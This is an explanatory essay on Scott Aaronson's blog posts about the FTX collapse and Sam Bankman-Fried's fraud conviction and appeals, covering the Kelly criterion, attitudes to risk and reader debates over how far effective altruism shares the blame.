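# Scott Aaronson's blog on the FTX collapse, Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

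## The fall of FTX and what Aaronson wrote about it

FTX was an online exchange where people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. It failed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' deposits missing, and a year later a New York jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had promised to give away nearly all of his fortune, and much of the effective altruism movement had made plans around that promise. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, wrote about the case twice on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized. He published *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* days after the collapse and *The Tragedy of SBF* just after the verdict. The posts drew 207 and 137 responses, including many objections that Aaronson answered.

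### From MIT to the Bahamas

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its followers compare causes by how much good the same resources would do in each. Some conclude that preventing rare catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, deserves far more money than it gets. One way to act on these ideas is "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. The reasoning is that a banker's donations may pay for several charity workers.

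Many effective altruists lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare. A deontological rule is a duty that holds even when breaking it seems to bring better results. Suppose someone leaves $1,000 for safekeeping with a friend who could use it to save a life. A friend who accepts a deontological rule against theft would return the money, while a strict utilitarian would have to work out the consequences, including the damage to trust, before deciding whether to return it.

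Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian from childhood. In comment 11 on the first post, Aaronson traced his career from a profile that the venture capital firm Sequoia, an investor in FTX, had published and then deleted. In 2013, when Bankman-Fried was studying physics at MIT, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, met him at a café in Harvard Square and persuaded him that earning to give was the way to live by his principles. He joined Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and donated to charity while he worked there. He then started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm that, according to Aaronson, people from the Center for Effective Altruism in Berkeley founded and ran. Alameda made its early profits from arbitrage, buying bitcoin in the West and selling it in Asia, where the price was higher.

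Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019 and later moved it to the Bahamas. By the autumn of 2022, he was estimated to be worth about $15 billion, and the FTX Future Fund was making grants for AI safety and other long-term causes. Aaronson presented this history as evidence that Bankman-Fried's altruism was sincere, but several of his readers rejected that view.

### The missing deposits and the criminal case

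Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, an exchange that held its customers' money, and Alameda, a trading firm meant to bet its own. Customer money reached Alameda in two ways. First, FTX in its early years lacked a bank account for customers' dollars, so customers wired their deposits to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the deposits to the customers' balances, but Alameda kept the dollars and used them. Second, FTX's software automatically closed an ordinary trader's positions when losses grew too large, but exempted Alameda. Alameda's balance could fall below zero, so in practice it could withdraw other customers' deposits, up to a limit that trial testimony put at $65 billion. Customers saw nothing unusual, because none of this changed the balances FTX showed them.

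A reader signing as marc argued in comment 5 on the first post that FTX had wronged its customers because they had given it money to hold on their behalf, whereas a client who gives money to a speculator accepts the risk of losing it. Brokers who deal in American shares work under rules meant to keep these two kinds of money apart. Another reader, Math Boy, recalled in comment 8 that when the bank Lehman Brothers failed, its American brokerage clients' securities were kept separate from the firm's own business, while hedge funds that had dealt with its London arm had to wait with the other creditors. Math Boy thought the same protection should have covered crypto, and blamed its absence on bitcoin not counting as a "security" in American law. That can be only part of the explanation, since FTX ran its main exchange offshore.

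The run on FTX began after the crypto news site CoinDesk revealed on 2 November 2022 that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that his company would sell its large holding of FTT. The token's price fell and customers rushed to withdraw. FTX no longer held all of their deposits, so it could not pay everyone, and on 8 November it stopped withdrawals. Binance agreed to rescue FTX but backed out a day later. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

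Bankman-Fried's trial opened in October 2023. Members of his inner circle testified against him in exchange for immunity or lighter sentences. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, gave the testimony Aaronson considered most dramatic. Adam Yedidia, a former student of Aaronson's at MIT, testified that he had confronted Bankman-Fried about $8 billion in missing deposits during a game of tennis. On 2 November, after only a few hours, the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

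In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Neumeister (2026) recounts in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand, and gave him no credit for the chance that some victims would get money back. Bankman-Fried must also forfeit $11.02 billion, which the appeals court later described as punishment, not restitution.

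On 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture. The defence had argued that Kaplan wrongly excluded evidence that FTX's investments were sound and that its investors would eventually be made whole. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the judges' answer that "FTX customers were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money" to Alameda, no matter how firmly he believed he could return it. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, connects this reasoning with *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a person who uses a material lie to trick someone into a contract commits fraud, even without intending to make the victim poorer. The recovery of customers' money, which is central to much of the argument in Aaronson's second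 post, is therefore not a legal defence, and Aaronson never offered it as one.

Bankman-Fried asked Kaplan for a new trial, then in April 2026 asked to withdraw the request because, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*, he did not expect a fair hearing from Kaplan. ABC News reported that Kaplan denied him a new trial. On 10 September he petitioned the Supreme Court. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* lists two questions. The first is whether prosecutors may show jurors the victims' losses in a case of this kind, a reasonable question if the law does not require an intent to cause loss. The second is whether the Constitution allows such a "crushing" fine. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gave 16 November as the deadline for the government's response and found no date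 on the docket for a decision on whether to hear the case.

He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. The Straits Times found the request on the website of the Justice Department's pardon office in June (*Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026). In a prison interview that October, he still insisted on his innocence, said FTX was a legitimate business that had suffered a bank run, and called getting a pardon an "uphill battle", as McKay reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (2026). As of the latest reports, from late October 2026, both the petition and the pardon request were undecided.

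### The first post, November 2022

Aaronson published his first post within five days of the bankruptcy filing. He was five months into a year's leave at OpenAI, where he worked on AI safety. Until the week before, he had been thinking of entering an essay competition run by the Future Fund. He had never met Bankman-Fried, although he had been a professor at MIT while Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate there. He knew about him mostly from an article in *The New Yorker*.

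Aaronson wrote about the collapse because he expected to be "called to account". He and Bankman-Fried had both been nerdy children in middle-class Jewish American families, had both found the summer programme Canada/USA Mathcamp transformative, and had many acquaintances in common. Both liked the idea that small groups of idealists with technical skills might help to save the world. Aaronson expected critics to treat the collapse as proof against everyone like them, and he wanted people to draw the right lesson from it.

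Aaronson argues that the fraud should be judged separately from everything that came before it. He asks readers to imagine that Apollo 11 had exploded in lunar orbit because of an oxygen tank that cracked partly because the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had secretly used a cheaper material to hide a budget overrun. People could learn a great deal from such a disaster about tanks, inspections, von Braun and NASA's safety culture, but not that flying to the moon was doomed from the start. Similarly, Aaronson holds that making billions in order to give them away remains admirable, while gambling with customers' deposits and lying about it deserves complete condemnation. He made this condemnation conditional because the accusations were then only days old.

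The "geometry of conscience" in the title is Aaronson's name for the habit of blaming people for misdeeds they never committed but that seem close to them in character or background. He wrote that people on social media had blamed him this way for eight years, granting that he treated women well but condemning him as the type of man who might not have. He refused to answer for his "doppelgängers in parallel universes", and so he would not condemn a hypothetical Bankman-Fried who had earned the same fortune honestly. He was lukewarm about cryptocurrency itself and conceded that there was a substantial case for calling it a Ponzi scheme, but he could not see why a crypto trader was morally worse than the millions who trade options and bonds.

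The Apollo comparison works only if the fraud was a separable part, like the tank, and Aaronson's critics challenged this. In comment 6, Danylo Yakymenko told him to stop reducing Bankman-Fried's guilt with unsuitable analogies and to ask how anyone could have predicted and prevented the outcome. Aaronson's own post partly answers that question. He thought Bankman-Fried's openly declared indifference to risk had probably helped create the conditions for the disaster, and he imagined talking him out of it when Bankman-Fried was a student. If he was right, one cause of the fraud was visible from the beginning, which fits poorly with his thesis.

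Aaronson added two updates to the top of the post. On 16 November he linked to an interview in which Kelsey Piper, a journalist, effective altruist and friend of his, asked Bankman-Fried moral questions directly. Aaronson was surprised by how cynical the answers were, and by Bankman-Fried's optimism about repairing everything, which he found "wildly divorced from reality". He stood by his main points but wrote that he now understood Bankman-Fried's psychology much less than he had thought, and that he had left out Bankman-Fried's detachment, impulsivity and apparent lying. On 15 December he linked to a post by Sarah Constantin, a former guest writer on his blog, and said he should have written that post and wished he had.

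### The second post, November 2023

*The Tragedy of SBF* is in part a review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. Lewis began his research six months before the collapse, when nearly everyone saw Bankman-Fried as a hero, and reviewers attacked him for staying too sympathetic. Aaronson thought the book was great, partly because Lewis hadn't known the ending. He contrasts it with "Whig history", in which knowledge of the outcome colours everything that precedes it. Lewis's readers see roughly what insiders saw and can ask themselves when they would have caught on. Aaronson also found the book hurried, and noted that Lewis never directly says whether Bankman-Fried ordered the transfer of customer deposits to Alameda. This is a serious gap in a book about this case, and it shows a drawback of telling the story through what people believed at the time.

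A reader called Alex objected in comment 12 that hindsight had nothing to do with it, because most respectable people had always known that such companies were corrupt and incompetent. The believers, Alex said, were simply louder. Aaronson had already argued in the post that the best crypto traders could have made fortunes by spotting FTX's weakness in time, and did not. In comment 14, he asked whether Alex would confidently predict that Coinbase, another large crypto exchange, would also collapse. The question is a good test, because someone can distrust a whole industry without knowing which company has spent its customers' money.

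The post's thesis is that Bankman-Fried did not have to commit his crimes, and that with "minor" changes he could still have been running a multibillion-dollar business honestly and giving the proceeds away. Aaronson credits Lewis with convincing him of this. He supports it with the exchange's profits, the recovery of most of the missing money and the sincerity of Bankman-Fried's beliefs, and he connects it to his general view that small accidents often change the course of history. His example is the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. He thinks there would probably be peace between Israel and Palestine if Rabin had walked down a staircase a little differently. When Sebastian Zimmer disputed his account of FTX's finances in comment 1, Aaronson replied in comment 3 that he was excusing nothing that happened "in this universe" and was asking whether the plan had worked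 in any nearby ones.

In the first post, Aaronson had explained that he never tried earning to give, partly because he lacked the brazenness for business and partly because he was selfish and preferred research, teaching and family life. He ended the later post by reproaching himself for not paying attention to how easily people were making money from the crypto bubble, and to which of his acquaintances were trying it, since he might have been able to warn them. Jay Gischer told him in comment 2 that he had nothing to regret, because profits from a bubble come at the expense of some anonymous buyer. Aaronson disagreed, answering in comment 5 that buying low, selling high and donating the gains to pandemic prevention "could've been a huge moral win".

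## Whether a mistaken view of risk led to the fraud

Aaronson's explanation of the fraud starts from a belief about money that Bankman-Fried defended in public. Economists use "utility" for a number that measures how good an outcome is. Under linear utility every extra dollar counts the same, so someone judges a bet only by its average result, and a sure $1 billion is worth exactly as much as a 50% chance of $2 billion. Under concave utility each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, so the risk of ending up with little also matters. The standard example is the logarithm, which gives every doubling the same value, so going from $1 million to $2 million is as good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

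Bankman-Fried thought that concave utility suited people who spend money on themselves. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes an April 2022 interview in which Bankman-Fried estimated that a donor could give away at least $100 billion before running out of good things to fund. He concluded that altruists should aim for enormous successes and accept a high chance of failure. The economist Tyler Cowen tested how far he would take this by asking whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, as long as the two Earths did not affect each other.

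### The technical error and the moral error

In comment 118 on the first post, Aaronson divided Bankman-Fried's failure into two errors. The "technical" error was extreme indifference to risk, which led him to repeat bets with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The "moral" error was to impose that indifference on customers who had not understood or agreed to it. Aaronson thought the technical error had led to the moral one. If the best act is the one with the highest average payoff, and the payoff is lives saved, then caution means fewer lives saved, and using customers' idle deposits starts to look like a duty. Bankman-Fried could even believe he was following the Golden Rule, because he would have accepted the same risk himself.

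This account explains Bankman-Fried's risk-taking better than ordinary greed does. Aaronson pointed out in comment 79 that a man who wanted only a life of luxury could have sat on FTX for years. Michael Lewis's book made Aaronson more confident in this account. It describes Bankman-Fried repeatedly considering a coin flip that would either triple the Earth or destroy it, and always choosing to flip. In comment 37 on the second post, Aaronson argued that Bankman-Fried needed either much better ethics or enough economics to understand the Kelly criterion.

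### How the Kelly criterion works

The Kelly criterion is a rule for sizing repeated bets, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. *The Kelly Criterion*, an introduction on a Stanford website, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. A gambler who starts with $100 and bets $1 on heads on each of 300 tosses can expect to win $60. Under Kelly's rule, the gambler bets 20% of whatever they have at each toss, which would typically turn the $100 into about $42,000. The rule allows large bets but limits their size.

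The limit comes from multiplication. Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet with probability p and stakes a fraction f of their current wealth each time. Every win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f, and every loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the growth rate per bet settles down to

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 2p − 1. For a bet won 51% of the time, the Kelly stake is 2%.

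Suppose the gambler stakes everything on that 51% bet ten times in a row. The average result is 1.22 times the original stake, so someone with linear utility would accept. But the gambler goes broke unless all ten bets win, and the chance of that is 0.12%. The whole average comes from that one case, in which the money grows 1,024-fold. Going broke this way is called gambler's ruin, and it becomes more likely with every further bet. The table shows what happens to $100 over 1,000 of these bets, where "typical" means the result with the expected 510 wins.

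| Share staked each time | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $116 | $122 |
| 2% (Kelly) | $122 | $149 |
| 4% | $100 | $222 |
| 10% | $5 | $737 |
| 100% | $0 | about $40 billion |

At 4%, twice the Kelly stake, growth falls to about zero. Beyond that the typical fortune shrinks, even though the average keeps rising. Mark Weitzman, a retired professional poker player, argued for caution in comment 152 on Aaronson's first post because gamblers seldom know their advantage exactly. Someone who stakes 2% because they think they win 51% of the time is betting twice the Kelly stake if the true figure is 50.5%.

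Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule and rejected it. In a 2020 Twitter thread, which Constantin quotes at length, he considered a bet that wins only 10% of the time but pays 10,000 times the stake. For someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake would be about $10,000. He said he would stake more like $50,000, because his utility was close to linear. This is less reckless than it sounds, because someone who made that bet ten times and won once would still multiply their money about tenfold, although the Kelly stake would multiply it almost 390-fold. On the 51% coin, by contrast, betting five times the Kelly stake leads to the $5 in the table.

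In the thread, Bankman-Fried also misunderstood Kelly as a rule for people with logarithmic utility, and so as a matter of taste. Duyal Yolcu corrected this in comment 72 on the first post, and thought that Aaronson's wording invited the same mistake. Kelly's argument needs no utility function. As the number of bets grows, the chance that a Kelly bettor ends up at least as rich as someone using a different staking rule approaches 100%. In Constantin's derivation too, the logarithm appears because the returns on repeated bets multiply, regardless of how the gambler feels about money.

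*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* disputes this, arguing that the best reasons for following Kelly do depend on logarithmic utility. Both sides accept the arithmetic in the table but disagree about whether a gambler who wants the highest average has made a mistake. Constantin answers that such a gambler lets wildly improbable outcomes decide everything, and describes those outcomes as having zero probability. A reader of her post objected that events with zero probability add nothing to an average. The reader is right, because after any finite number of bets the winning streak has a tiny but nonzero probability and a payoff large enough to dominate the average. Bankman-Fried could therefore be consistent if he truly accepted near-certain ruin, and his answer to Cowen suggests that he did. Frank Lantz, a game designer, similarly says that the error feels obvious but is hard to pin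 down.

Constantin's other objection, that charitable giving has diminishing returns, is harder to answer because it concerns facts about charity. The first million dollars given to an organisation usually does more good than the tenth, since it pays for the most important work. The FTX Future Fund supported many small, new groups, and each further billion would have had to go to weaker projects. Linear utility therefore described Bankman-Fried's own giving poorly. Constantin also notes that he needed no unusual theory to justify founding FTX. He had put its chance of success at 20% at most, but almost anyone would find a one-in-five chance of building a business that earns hundreds of millions a year attractive.

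### Whether concave utility would have ruled out the gamble

Aaronson wrote in his first post that he would have tried to persuade Bankman-Fried to adopt a utility function that ranks $1 billion in hand above a 50% chance of $15 billion. A logarithmic function does this only if the cause has little other money. Let W be the money, in billions, that the cause already has from other sources, and suppose that losing the gamble forfeits only the sure billion. The sure billion is then better only if (W + 1)² is greater than W(W + 15), which means W is below 1/13, or about $77 million. Pandemic prevention, one of Bankman-Fried's main causes, gets far more than that from governments, so logarithmic utility would favour the gamble.

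The answer changes when failure does damage. Suppose the cause has $10 billion from elsewhere. Someone with logarithmic utility would take the sure $1 billion if failure would also destroy more than about $5.2 billion. Someone with linear utility who counted the damage would also refuse the gamble, but only if the damage exceeded $13 billion. Aaronson's example gets most of its force from such damage, since he imagined a failure that left customers, employees and the whole movement with "less than nothing".

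The commenter dankane had pressed this objection throughout the first thread. In comment 91, he or she argued that Bankman-Fried's fault was to count only the money he might donate and leave out the harm to customers and to the movement's reputation. Aaronson replied that Bankman-Fried might have counted all of it and still found the gamble worthwhile, because of linear utility. On the numbers above, that is possible if the damage lies between $5.2 billion and $13 billion. Below that range the gamble is worthwhile under both kinds of utility, and above it under neither.

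In comment 97, dankane used a hypothetical to separate Bankman-Fried's view of risk from the wrong of gambling with customers' deposits. Suppose a stranger had promised $1 billion to Bankman-Fried's chosen charity, on condition that he ran FTX exactly as before and gave the stranger any profits. The charity's money would then be certain, so how he valued uncertain donations wouldn't matter, but gambling with customers' deposits would be just as wrong.

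Donor lotteries, another of dankane's examples, show that risk can be good for charity. A hundred people each put in $1,000, and the winner decides where to give the full $100,000. Each entrant still directs $1,000 on average, but the winner has a reason to do many hours of research that would not be worthwhile for $1,000. Someone who valued the money they direct logarithmically would refuse to enter, because losing would leave them with zero to direct and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In comment 128 Aaronson agreed that linear utility is fine here, because nobody risks wiping out themselves, their customers or the people they want to help. He said the purpose of concave utility is to keep away from zero. But as dankane answered, 99 of the 100 entrants do end up with zero to direct. The lottery is harmless because the losers hurt nobody.

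The last of these cases is a small FTX. Bankman-Fried has already given $1 billion to charity and runs a tiny exchange, worth tens of millions, as recklessly as he ran the real one. These sums are so small compared with $1 billion that the logarithm is almost a straight line. If he maximized the logarithm and ignored the customers, he would accept a coin flip that wins $20 million for charity or loses $18 million of the customers' money. Yet the small fraud seems as wrong as the large one. Aaronson did not reply to this case, and it is a serious problem for his claim that understanding Kelly could have made up for bad ethics.

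Small donors can reasonably take some risks that Bankman-Fried could not. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* defends staking all of one's donation money on a 51% double-or-nothing bet, except where others could suffer badly. Kelly's rule supports this when applied to all the money available to a cause. The Kelly stake for that bet is 2% of the total, so a donor who holds less than 2% can stake everything they have. Ilya Zakharevich noted in comment 182 on the first post that this works only if different donors' bets are independent, and that large crowds may find few independent bets to make. The argument also doesn't extend to Bankman-Fried, because his fortune was a large part of the total.

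### Simpler explanations

Many readers thought this missed the point. In comment 54, oli wrote that FTX had broken a promise not to touch customers' deposits, which was wrong whatever anyone thinks about risk. MK agreed in comment 114 that the crime was gambling with the deposits, and that the theory behind the bets was secondary. Aaronson told oli that he was trying to explain what had tempted Bankman-Fried, not to defend him. That is a fair distinction, since a belief can help cause a crime without excusing it. MK eventually accepted that they no longer disagreed, but thought "pushing risk-neutrality onto his customers" was too mild a description of stealing.

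A reader called nadbor found a flaw in the Golden Rule argument. Customers carried the risk of loss, but Bankman-Fried was never going to share the winnings with them. Suppose Alameda takes a customer's $100 and stakes it on the 51% bet. If Alameda wins, it keeps the profit and the customer still has $100. If it loses, the customer has nothing. The customer ends up with $51 on average, so even one with linear utility would refuse. Aaronson largely conceded the point in comment 129, adding only that while crypto prices were rising, Bankman-Fried could have told himself that his customers' trades were still good bets for them. Aaronson's explanation that customers were simply more averse to risk than Bankman-Fried is therefore too generous.

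Aaronson had also told oli that a utilitarian can explain why the gamble was wrong only by appealing to the diminishing value of money, and that anyone who says Bankman-Fried had no right to impose the risk has moved to a deontological rule. Vanessa Kosoy offered a third possibility in comment 112 on Aaronson's first post. She wrote that money is only a means, so its value depends on what a cause lacks at the time, and that in AI safety a scandal could do more harm than extra money could do good. She also argued that people who think alike tend to act alike, so someone considering breaking an ethical norm should imagine everyone similar breaking it too. If every trader with a good cause secretly borrowed deposits, people would stop making deposits. This argument gives a utilitarian a strong reason to keep promises, whether or not money has diminishing value, and Aaronson did not answer it.

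Other readers questioned whether the theory had led to the fraud. David Karger saw a familiar story of an idealist who succeeds, becomes impressed with himself and starts to cut corners. He wrote in comment 60 that it was no surprise that Bankman-Fried defended linear utility, since it had justified the actions that made him rich. In comment 73 Aaronson fully agreed with the story of gradual corruption, and said he had been looking for a different level of explanation: the reasoning that could let a person of conscience feel right at every step. Weitzman's explanation did not involve philosophy. He had watched talented poker players lose everything because, once they were behind, they cared only about getting even.

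Evidence from the trial fits gradual corruption well. In comment 23 on Aaronson's second post, Adam Treat quoted *The Verge*'s report of testimony by FTX co-founder Gary Wang. According to the report, Alameda's balance first went negative in late 2019, and the amounts it took then grew step by step. Caroline Ellison testified that when she started at Alameda, she would not have believed that she would one day send lenders false balance sheets, but that she became comfortable with it over time. Aaronson did not dispute any of this. People can slide into fraud this way with or without a theory, so the testimony doesn't show how much the theory contributed.

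Tu, who had traded at a competitor of Jane Street, had the most relevant experience of the commenters. Tu agreed with Aaronson that bad bet sizing helped ruin Alameda, but wrote in comment 107 that Bankman-Fried must have understood bet sizing, because Jane Street trains its traders in it. Tu thought his disregard for truth was a deeper fault, shown by his false assurances, his misleading balance sheet and his failure to examine his own theory. A year later Tu added that Alameda had no advantage in its trading. If so, linear utility cannot explain its bets either, because someone who wants the highest average return would not make bets that lose money on average.

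Tu also supplied the best causal argument for Aaronson's side. By Tu's account, Alameda lost a great deal of money, then took customers' money to meet its lenders' demands. Smaller bets would have meant smaller losses, and Bankman-Fried might never have had to choose between failure and theft. The negative balance in 2019 weakens this argument, because it shows that Alameda was already drawing on FTX long before the losses of 2022. Smaller bets might have kept the fraud small but would not have prevented it.

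### Whether one conversation could have changed the outcome

In the second post, Aaronson suggested that a single conversation might have led Bankman-Fried to a safer kind of utilitarianism. He reasoned that Bankman-Fried would change his life when he heard a good argument, as he had after meeting MacAskill and after a conversation with Yedidia that made him a vegan, although he found it very hard to give up chicken.

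Readers doubted both the precedents and the conclusion. JC noted in comment 136 that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he met MacAskill, and would probably have found the movement anyway. Both conversations had shown him what followed from beliefs he already held, whereas Aaronson wanted to change one of them. In comment 4, fred suggested that a dozen conversations attempting this might already have failed. Ilio argued in comment 38 that Bankman-Fried may have chosen a sensible strategy for the wrong game. In a forecasting contest where the winner takes everything and the losers pay nothing, reckless guesses give the best chance of winning. Someone who believed that disaster was close, and that only a huge sum could prevent it, might see the world as that kind of contest, and a lesson on Kelly would not change that belief.

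The record supports fred. Jane Street taught its traders to size their bets, and Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether repeated double-or-nothing bets would leave him with nothing. He replied that they might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Aaronson imagined reaching him in 2013, when he was still a student and perhaps easier to persuade, and advising him to value money logarithmically. But by 2020 Bankman-Fried had considered that idea and dismissed it as suitable for people with smaller goals. Yolcu's argument would have been harder to dismiss, because it applies to anyone who wants to be rich in the long run, including someone who plans to give all the money away. It might have made him a more careful trader, but to keep him from using customers' deposits, someone would also have had to persuade him that their losses counted and that their money was not his to bet.

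## Whether effective altruism shares the blame

Aaronson's complaint about the "geometry of conscience" rests on the principle that people are responsible for what they did, not for what others like them did. On this principle, effective altruism shares the blame only if it did something wrong itself.

In comment 170 on the first post, Aaronson qualified the principle. He wrote that society punishes even drunk drivers who hit nobody, because they could too easily have hit someone. He rejected condemning a person merely for having a personality that might have led to harm, when that person had not hurt, endangered or meant to hurt anyone. By this standard, the movement could share the blame without knowing about the fraud if its teaching or its leaders' conduct made a fraud more likely.

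A mathematician called Michael thought that Aaronson had no reason to feel accused. He wrote in comment 42 that he was just as male, Jewish and nerdy as Aaronson, but felt no responsibility for Bankman-Fried. He asked whether Aaronson also felt heroic when Volodymyr Zelenskyy stood up to Russia. Aaronson replied that he was worried because the people who condemned Bankman-Fried described Aaronson in the same words, not because he was Jewish. This complaint about hostile critics doesn't answer those who had specific objections to the movement.

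### Whether the Apollo comparison flatters FTX

Nick Drozd objected in comment 139 that Apollo could have achieved something impressive, whereas FTX never pretended to. He added that even Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos was a fraud, falsely claimed to have invented something. Amir Safavi found the comparison to Apollo offensive. In comment 31 on Aaronson's first post, he accused exchanges like FTX of taking money from ordinary people drawn in by Super Bowl ads, and compared "earning to give" with the indulgences the Catholic Church once sold to sinners.

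Aaronson conceded that FTX and Alameda did not seem to have invented anything. But in his comparison, the moon landing stands for the donations, and trading only funded them. The comparison can hold without any inventions, as long as making the money did no serious harm.

Several readers thought effective altruism shared the blame. KFS argued in comment 43 that trading in futures helps the wider economy, for example by softening price shocks when war threatens, but that crypto traders only win what others lose. KFS said crypto trading therefore does good only if the winner spends the money better than the losers would have, and thought it arrogant to assume so. A reader of the second post, J.D., asked how anyone could know that a few billion more for AI safety would do more good than a million people paying their bills or retiring earlier. Aaronson answered in comment 61 that buying bitcoin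 in 2011 and selling it in 2021 was at worst like winning big at a casino. J.D. replied that a casino's odds are public, while the last buyers in a bubble would never have bought if they had known their odds.

Michael M made a more general case against harmful careers in comment 67 on Aaronson's first post. An oil company that pays someone $1 million expects the work to bring in more than that, so the harm may exceed anything the salary can repair. Defenders of earning to give answer that someone else would take the job and spend the money on luxuries. Michael M thought that if enough talented people refused such jobs, the industry could do less harm.

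These are good objections to some careers, but not to earning to give in general, since a surgeon can also donate most of their salary. They show that a donor has to subtract the harm done by the work from the good done by the money. Effective altruists should accept this more readily than anyone, because they already judge actions by comparing consequences.

### Whether the movement was a victim

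When the commenter util farmer suggested effective altruism could have done better, Aaronson asked in comment 24 what should have alerted it. He argued that Binance had a strong motive to expose a rival, yet apparently knew nothing until CoinDesk published its article. He called the movement a victim and compared blaming it to blaming a battered spouse for choosing an abusive partner.

In comment 29, util farmer answered with the example of a university. Outstanding research by a professor reflects well on the university, but if the research turns out to be fraudulent, it reflects badly on the university, regardless of what the hiring committee saw. Util farmer argued that effective altruism would have gained credit from an honest billionaire who took up its ideas, so it should lose credit for a dishonest one. Util farmer later added that some customers had probably lost their savings because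 of the movement's ties with Bankman-Fried, and that the movement bore part of the responsibility.

The university argument is about competence and Aaronson's reply is about guilt. Both can be right, because a victim can deserve sympathy and still have shown poor judgement. The point about customers is harder for Aaronson to answer, because a battered spouse does not usually recommend the abuser to other people.

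Michael Vassar, a long-standing critic of the movement, went much further. In comment 6 on Aaronson's second post, he called effective altruism "a huge scam" and linked to a friend's writing as evidence. Charles A detailed a milder charge, that the movement spent too much on itself, citing two castles bought as meeting places and a 2021 "expansion budget" of $6.28 million at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main institution. Ilya M. explained that this was the Centre's whole budget if it made its planned hires, not money for expansion, and Charles A admitted his mistake. The castles are at most evidence of extravagance, and Aaronson, who allowed that they looked "pretty posh", wanted to hear of a cheaper venue before he condemned them.

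### Aaronson's dilemma

In comment 20 on the first post, Aaronson challenged critics who claim both that Bankman-Fried's actions discredit effective altruism, and even utilitarianism, and that those actions did not do the most good. He told them to "pick one or the other". If the fraud did more harm than good, it was wrong by utilitarian standards too, so it seems unfair to count it against utilitarianism.

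One reply, from util farmer, is that effective altruism is also a community, with leaders and organisations. If its members fail to live up to its principle, that discredits them, even if the principle is sound.

A theory can also be correct about which acts are best and still be a bad guide for the people who use it. If a medicine cures at ten milligrams and kills at eleven, a doctor would be foolish to let patients measure it with a spoon. In comment 64, SR made a similar point about communism, arguing that although most communists do not advocate mass murder, so many communist governments have ended in it that the doctrine deserves some of the blame. David Karger agreed and added that both theories are useful simplifications that become dangerous when people forget what the theories leave out.

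Aaronson accepted much of this in the same comment that set out the dilemma. He wrote that Bankman-Fried's actions illustrated the hazards of a severe utilitarianism, with linear utility and almost no deontological rules. Even if it works on paper, he wrote, it might be too dangerous for fallible humans to apply. In effect, he made both claims he had told his critics to choose between. He did not find this painful, because he had only ever supported a moderate version, which meant judging actions by their likely consequences far more than most people do.

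In comment 9, util farmer suggested, as a safeguard, that utilitarians should distrust their own calculations when these favour something that most people consider immoral and that would also raise the utilitarians' own status. Taking customers' deposits to keep a famous company in business fits that description.

*Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism*, an essay on the blog Dorf on Law, argues that the scandal does not discredit the general idea of getting the most good from a donation, but that earning to give as Bankman-Fried practised it is open to all the usual objections to utilitarianism. The essay adds that one failure need not discourage a committed utilitarian, who can hope that the next person to try will succeed. This is concerning because the next person may also think that the only mistake was getting caught.

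### How sincere Bankman-Fried was

All of this assumes that Bankman-Fried believed what he said. If he was a con man from the start, his philosophy explains little, and the main lesson is to get better at spotting con men. Aaronson wrote in comment 146 that critics of effective altruism should welcome his view, since it was the one that called for serious reflection on utilitarianism.

Aaronson's best evidence that Bankman-Fried was sincere is his early giving. Bankman-Fried donated most of his earnings from Jane Street, even though a utilitarian could easily have justified keeping the money for his next venture, as Aaronson noted in comment 24 on the second post. He was also a utilitarian long before he had anything to gain from it, and Aaronson had never heard of a con that went back to childhood. Aaronson also cited Bankman-Fried's willingness to talk to journalists and his modest habits,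 such as sleeping on a beanbag in the office, but this evidence is weaker because a con man might do both to win trust.

Readers replied that Bankman-Fried lived in a penthouse worth up to $40 million. Aaronson thought this was barely extravagant for ten people, most of whom believed they were billionaires, and later cited Lewis's report that Bankman-Fried used almost none of its amenities. Adam Treat answered that Imelda Marcos, the former first lady of the Philippines, didn't wear all of her shoes either. The penthouse is weak evidence of Bankman-Fried's motives, since he may have wanted it to attract staff, impress visitors or enjoy himself.

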